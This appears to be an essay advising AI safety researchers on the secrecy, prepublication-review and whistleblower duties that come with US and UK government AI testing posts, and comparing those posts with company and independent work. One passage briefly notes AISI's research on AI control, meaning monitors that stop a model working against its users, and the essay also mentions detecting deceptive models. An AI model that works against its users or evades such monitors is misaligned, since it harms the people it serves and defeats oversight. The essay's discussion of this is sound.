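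The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes more testing classified. Under its classified process for measuring hacking abilities, the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A researcher who worked on this process might be unable to say later whether a well-known model crossed the threshold.

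Companies' early access arrangements under the order also include nondisclosure requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that participating companies may face closer questions about model design, training data and safety tests. Testers could therefore learn more trade secrets than they would from attacking a finished chatbot. The detailed terms are hard for outsiders to check. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to hand over key documents about the testing scheme, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

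Researchers who stay outside government might also take on these duties through a new reserve. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued three days after the order, told officials to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of non-government experts within 120 days. That deadline passed in early October. The memorandum doesn't specify what clearances members would need, what agreements they would sign or whether they would have to submit later papers for review. It also calls for a classified annex, and no secrecy terms for the reserve seem to be public.

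The reserve could resemble an earlier proposal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* recommended a pool of experts whom the government clears in advance and calls up in a crisis. Under that model, a university researcher might take on lifelong secrecy duties for a few weeks of work, though members who never saw anything classified would have little to keep secret. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the reserve "novel and untested" and lists clearance delays among its practical problems.

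Some silence at CAISI has little to do with these forms or the fear of prosecution. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff.

### The five acts under US law

A former CAISI evaluator who signed only Form 312 can usually publish new research without asking the government first, as long as it contains nothing classified or confidential. Someone who left the NSA to study AI hacking will more often need a review, because it may be unclear whether the paper draws on protected methods. Former ODNI staff must submit any paper that discusses national security. Nuclear work needs particular care whatever the researcher's former agency, because new results could be Restricted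 Data.

The First Amendment strongly protects general criticism of AI policy, and reviewers are not supposed to cut an opinion because it is embarrassing. But the duty to submit can still apply to a harmless opinion. A former ODNI official who writes that the government's AI policy weakens national security must submit the article for review before publishing it, while a former CAISI employee who signed only Form 312 could publish the same article without submitting it.

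An unpublished model weakness may be classified, since the government can classify vulnerabilities in systems that relate to national security. If it is, a researcher who signed Form 312 may not describe it without authorisation and could be prosecuted for doing so. An unclassified weakness may still be a company's trade secret. The Trade Secrets Act is worded mainly for current federal employees, so it less clearly covers former ones, but the company could sue under other trade secret laws.

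A leaked classified result stays classified until the government declassifies it, so confirming it can break Form 312 even after newspapers have printed it. UK prosecutors would usually have to prove harm to convict an ordinary former tester, but the US government can enforce the contract without proving any. Denying a leaked result can also be risky, because it tells readers that the leaked version is wrong. It is safest to decline to comment on whether a leaked document is real.

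Telling a member of Congress about a safety concern is generally lawful if the information is neither classified nor otherwise protected. For classified concerns, the safest first step is to go to an inspector general. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, intelligence employees and contractors can report an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a false statement to Congress. The inspector general normally has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and it can then go to the intelligence committees. If the complaint does not reach the committees, the employee can approach them directly after giving notice and following security instructions. Disagreement with public policy does not count as an urgent concern, so a tester who only thinks the government is moving too fast couldn't use this route.

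Staff outside the intelligence agencies can take concerns to Congress somewhat more easily. Whistleblower law protects them when they tell Congress about serious dangers to public safety. The protection covers classified information only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. Congress wrote most of these protections for current employees. A former researcher should therefore ask the inspector general's office which ones still apply, and how to share classified details securely, before contacting a legislator's staff, who may not have clearances.

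## How career advice weighs lost speech against work inside government

Career advice on government AI work explains in detail how to get the job but includes very little about what people are allowed to say after they leave. This gap matters because secrecy duties, unlike most parts of a job, continue after resignation.

### What advisers tell applicants

80,000 Hours is a British charity that advises people on careers, with a focus on reducing risks from AI. Its review *AI safety in national security* (2026) covers work in US defence and intelligence. The main attraction it describes is influence. Government spending shapes what AI companies build, so officials can push for or against particular safety features. The US government also has unusual resources for stopping others from misusing AI.

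According to the review's summary, entry is slow, much of the work is classified, and there is a serious risk of contributing to harm, for instance by lending legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI. Most roles are in or near Washington, and staff may have no colleagues motivated mainly by AI safety.

The summary comes closest to addressing later speech when it says that many roles "limit your lifestyle and personal expression". It does not say whether those limits end with the job, though many probably do. For example, Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual* requires people who hold Energy Department clearances to take random drug tests and report all foreign travel, including holidays. These requirements presumably end when the clearance does. But the same list includes signing a nondisclosure agreement, and such agreements usually last much longer.

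Other advisers focus on how to enter government. In *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* (2026), Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, treats security clearances mainly as a question of timing. People who already have a clearance can start sooner, but many relevant roles don't need one. Horizon lists some of the work at CAISI, the Energy Department, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management as unclassified. Intelligence agencies generally require a full clearance, often with a polygraph test, and getting one can take a year or more.

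RAND's guide for applicants, by Walsh and colleagues, has sections on finances and personal relationships because either can cause an application to fail. An older list of high-value jobs on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes names one drawback of government work, that it probably takes a long time to have an impact. In early 2025 a federal employee working on AI policy asked 80,000 Hours whether to stay in government. The reply, in *Ask a career advisor*, discusses job insecurity, burnout and the shortage of expertise, but not secrecy.

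This emphasis is partly reasonable, because someone who fails vetting never has to worry about a secrecy agreement and many roles involve nothing classified. But a researcher who builds a career on publishing could follow all of this advice and still overlook the limits on what they can publish later, which matter most to them. Horizon's division between cleared and uncleared roles is probably the most useful part of the advice for such a person, though Horizon offers it as advice about speed.

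### The case for going in

Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to join AISI as a research director in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written shortly before leaving for family reasons, Irving calls the role a favourite job to date and describes plenty of access to very senior decision makers. Within days of arriving, Irving was checking the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. More recently, AISI's test results for Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, got wide attention in the British and other governments.

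Those two examples are public. Irving adds that much of what AISI does happens "behind the scenes" and assures readers that this work is real, but they can't check. Irving is in a good position to know, but is also recruiting for AISI in the same post and will stay on as an adviser. The assurance is some evidence that AISI has hidden influence, but almost no evidence of how much.

The argument from scarce expertise is easier to check. Horizon reports that some agencies with important tasks under the June 2026 directives have at most a handful of full-time staff working on AI. One more expert can noticeably expand what such an office can do. 80,000 Hours puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million a year, and its podcast host, Rob Wiblin, estimates that the UK spends roughly 50 times as much relative to the size of its economy. So an extra researcher probably adds more to an American office than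 to AISI, which already has a deep technical team.

Scarcity doesn't guarantee influence, though. Horizon notes that the June executive order gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role in the new testing scheme, despite the centre's experience. It also notes that the Treasury went from very limited involvement in AI policy to a leading part within about six months. A researcher could join the right office and find a year later that the decisions have moved elsewhere. The researcher would lose access to those decisions but still be bound by any promise to keep classified information secret.

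Irving also says that AISI's work is sometimes good because AISI is inside government, and sometimes because it is an independent research organisation full of talented people. Only the benefits of being inside government justify extra secrecy. A researcher who mostly wants good colleagues and freedom from company priorities might find both at a nonprofit, with fewer lasting duties. Irving's next job is to start a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

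### The case for staying outside

Open research has an advantage over confidential advice because anyone can use and correct it. A published method for detecting deceptive models can help every company and government that reads it, while a briefing to a minister helps only if the minister acts.

Wiblin argues at 80,000 Hours that public pressure from journalists, campaigners and objecting staff has an impressive record of changing AI companies' behaviour, considering how little effort has gone into it. Wiblin wants more experts to explain the facts to journalists and politicians, which secrecy duties make harder.

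Supporters of government work can reply that outsiders often warn about the wrong things because they haven't seen the test results. Joining government also doesn't always mean giving up open research. AISI publishes a good deal, and some of the methods it has published on have since become normal practice. When it began research on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if the model is working against its users, no developer had such defences. Irving reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. This suggests the institute was working on something useful, though it doesn't prove that AISI caused the change.

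How much a person loses therefore depends on what they would otherwise have done. They lose a lot by moving to secret work if other researchers build on their papers, but very little if they write good internal memos and rarely publish.

Secrecy also makes the advice itself less reliable. People can't describe what they achieved on a classified project, or explain that it went nowhere, so advisers mostly hear from those who are free to talk and want to. It isn't obvious which way this biases advisers, but positive and negative accounts both deserve less weight than they would in an open field. Secrecy also hurts individual researchers, because those applying for academic jobs may have a gap of several years in their publication record.

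The usual reply is correct that hidden impact is still impact, but applicants don't have to take that impact on trust. They can ask the team for two or three decisions that its work changed and that staff may discuss. If a team has existed for years and can't name any, that is a bad sign, even allowing for secrecy.

Researchers who leave government may say less than the rules allow. Julia Curlee argues in *The Censorship Machine* (2026) that current and former American national security staff have learned to stay silent because of retaliation and personal incentives. Curlee's examples include the removal of all six of the FBI's executive assistant directors and the sidelining of 160 staff on loan to the National Security Council. These actions targeted people in government jobs, so they are only indirect evidence about what former researchers dare to publish. Still, someone who hopes to return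 to government might avoid even lawful criticism because of them. Prepublication review, which the Federation of American Scientists has called "increasingly onerous", also discourages people from writing anything they would have to submit.

A researcher can reduce some of this caution by getting clear written guidance and documenting unclassified work carefully. These steps do little to ease fear of retaliation, especially for people who depend on government contracts.

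Secrecy also increases the risk of contributing to harm. An employee at an ordinary company who decides that a project is dangerous can often resign and explain why, at least in outline. Someone on a classified project can also resign, but may be able to explain why only to an inspector general or another approved official. If those officials do nothing, the public may never learn that anyone objected. One reply is that somebody will do the work anyway, so it is better for that person to care about safety. This argument is reasonable for people who would object and be heard, but weak for junior staff on a project whose direction is already fixed.

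### What AI companies ask for instead

Government work looks less restrictive when the alternative is a job at an AI company. In November 2026 The Washington Post reported that many staff at Google DeepMind in London had signed terms that bar them from criticising Google, even after they leave. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it does not enforce the ban against former staff and has rewritten the contract for new staff. Researchers want it to change the old contracts too. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), which summarises the Post's report, notes that it is unclear whether Google could enforce the clause. But one employee said the aim was to intimidate staff, which the clause can do even if Google never takes anyone to court.

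A ban on criticism is broader in one way than official secrecy, because it can cover arguments made from public facts. A former DeepMind researcher with an old contract could, on paper, breach it by using public facts to argue that Google's safety policy is weak, while a former AISI researcher can say the same about the government's policy quite freely. But breaching official secrecy can bring harsher penalties, since Google can at most sue, while a government can prosecute people who reveal its secrets.

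In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of breaking its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three deny this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Wiblin considers the evidence against the researchers very weak, but that is a commentator's opinion, and outsiders can't see the full record. Whoever is right, safety staff at a company can lose their jobs in a dispute over what they told an outsider while employed there.

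Researchers who work at companies may also be subject to state secrecy. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), Reuters reported in December that the NSA could require security clearances for AI companies' work on cryptography, and a first look at their findings. Someone who chose a company to avoid a clearance might then need one anyway.

Independent organisations have more freedom, but they often get their access on a company's terms. According to 80,000 Hours, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and Anthropic redacted much of the resulting report. A university researcher who tests only public models can publish nearly everything, but sees much less. Independent work is a realistic option for more people than it used to be. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads grantmaking on AI governance at the funder Coefficient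 Giving, told 80,000 Hours that many new independent organisations could attract substantial funding, but that there are too few people to build them.

### Choosing among three posts

Suppose an American researcher has a good record of papers on alignment and wants to keep publishing. AISI, which can hire Americans, offers an unclassified alignment post. A US national laboratory offers a cleared post testing whether models can help people make weapons. The NSA offers a job assessing models' hacking abilities. The details would vary with the contract, but the likely terms look like this:

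| | AISI alignment post | National laboratory testing post | NSA post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Company researchers, some unreleased models, British officials | Classified test results and weapons expertise | Intelligence, and tests that help decide which models get special treatment |
| Likely secrecy duties | Official Secrets Act, civil service confidentiality, company terms | Form 312, company terms, Restricted Data rules for nuclear work | Forms 312 and 4414, the NSA's own rules, company terms |
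| Publishing later | Usually free for new alignment work | Usually free on alignment, difficult on weapons | Review for drafts that may touch protected material |
| Reversibility | High | Fairly high if the researcher returns to a different subject | Low for anyone who wants to write about AI and hacking |

The AISI post looks best for this researcher. Alignment work seldom produces findings that a criminal could use right away, so there is less reason to keep it secret. Irving's account also suggests that the post would give the researcher real contact with policy, but little access to intelligence.

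The laboratory post is better than it first appears. Its secrets would mostly concern weapons, which overlap little with the alignment work the researcher wants to publish. The researcher would mainly lose time, because results from the job might never be made public. The post would be a much worse choice for a biologist who planned to keep writing about AI and biological weapons.

The NSA post offers the most influence over the important decision of which models count as "covered frontier models". Its secrecy obligations also extend furthest into later work on AI and hacking. Someone who cares more about influencing that decision than about publishing could still reasonably take the post.

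The order of jobs also matters. A researcher can do open work first and apply for a clearance later, but one who starts with classified work will still know things they can't discuss after they leave. That is a good reason to start with the unclassified post when the choice is close. The argument against waiting is that AI policy changes quickly and clearances take a long time. In June, Horizon told people considering public service that the next six months might be among the best and most important times to enter. If that was right, a researcher who starts a year of vetting now could arrive after some of the main decisions.

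### Questions to ask before accepting

Applicants have the most room to ask while they have an offer and haven't yet signed anything. American intelligence agencies make a conditional offer first and a final one only after vetting, as the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* explains, so there are usually months in which to get answers. These are worth having in writing:

1. Which agreements will I sign, and can I read blank copies now? In the UK, it is also worth asking whether the post is likely to make the holder a notified person.
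2. Will I have to submit later writing for review? If so, the applicant needs to know which subjects the duty covers, whether it ever ends and how long the office takes over a short paper rather than a book.
3. Can I keep my unclassified work separate? This might mean separate projects and computers, and the right to decline a classified briefing on a subject the researcher plans to publish on. A briefing that seems interesting but isn't needed for the job could complicate years of later papers.
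4. What happens to papers I have already started? A co-author outside government may not want to wait for an agency's approval.
5. Which company terms will bind me personally, and when do they expire?
6. What have people published after leaving this post? Former staff can explain how long approval took and what they decided not to write. Their publication lists are better evidence than a recruiter's assurance that publishing is usually fine.
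7. Who can I tell if I think something dangerous is happening, and will that route still be open after I leave?

A lawyer can help answer these questions. The best time to see one is before the job starts, when the applicant knows no secrets from it and can freely discuss their publishing plans and the blank agreements.
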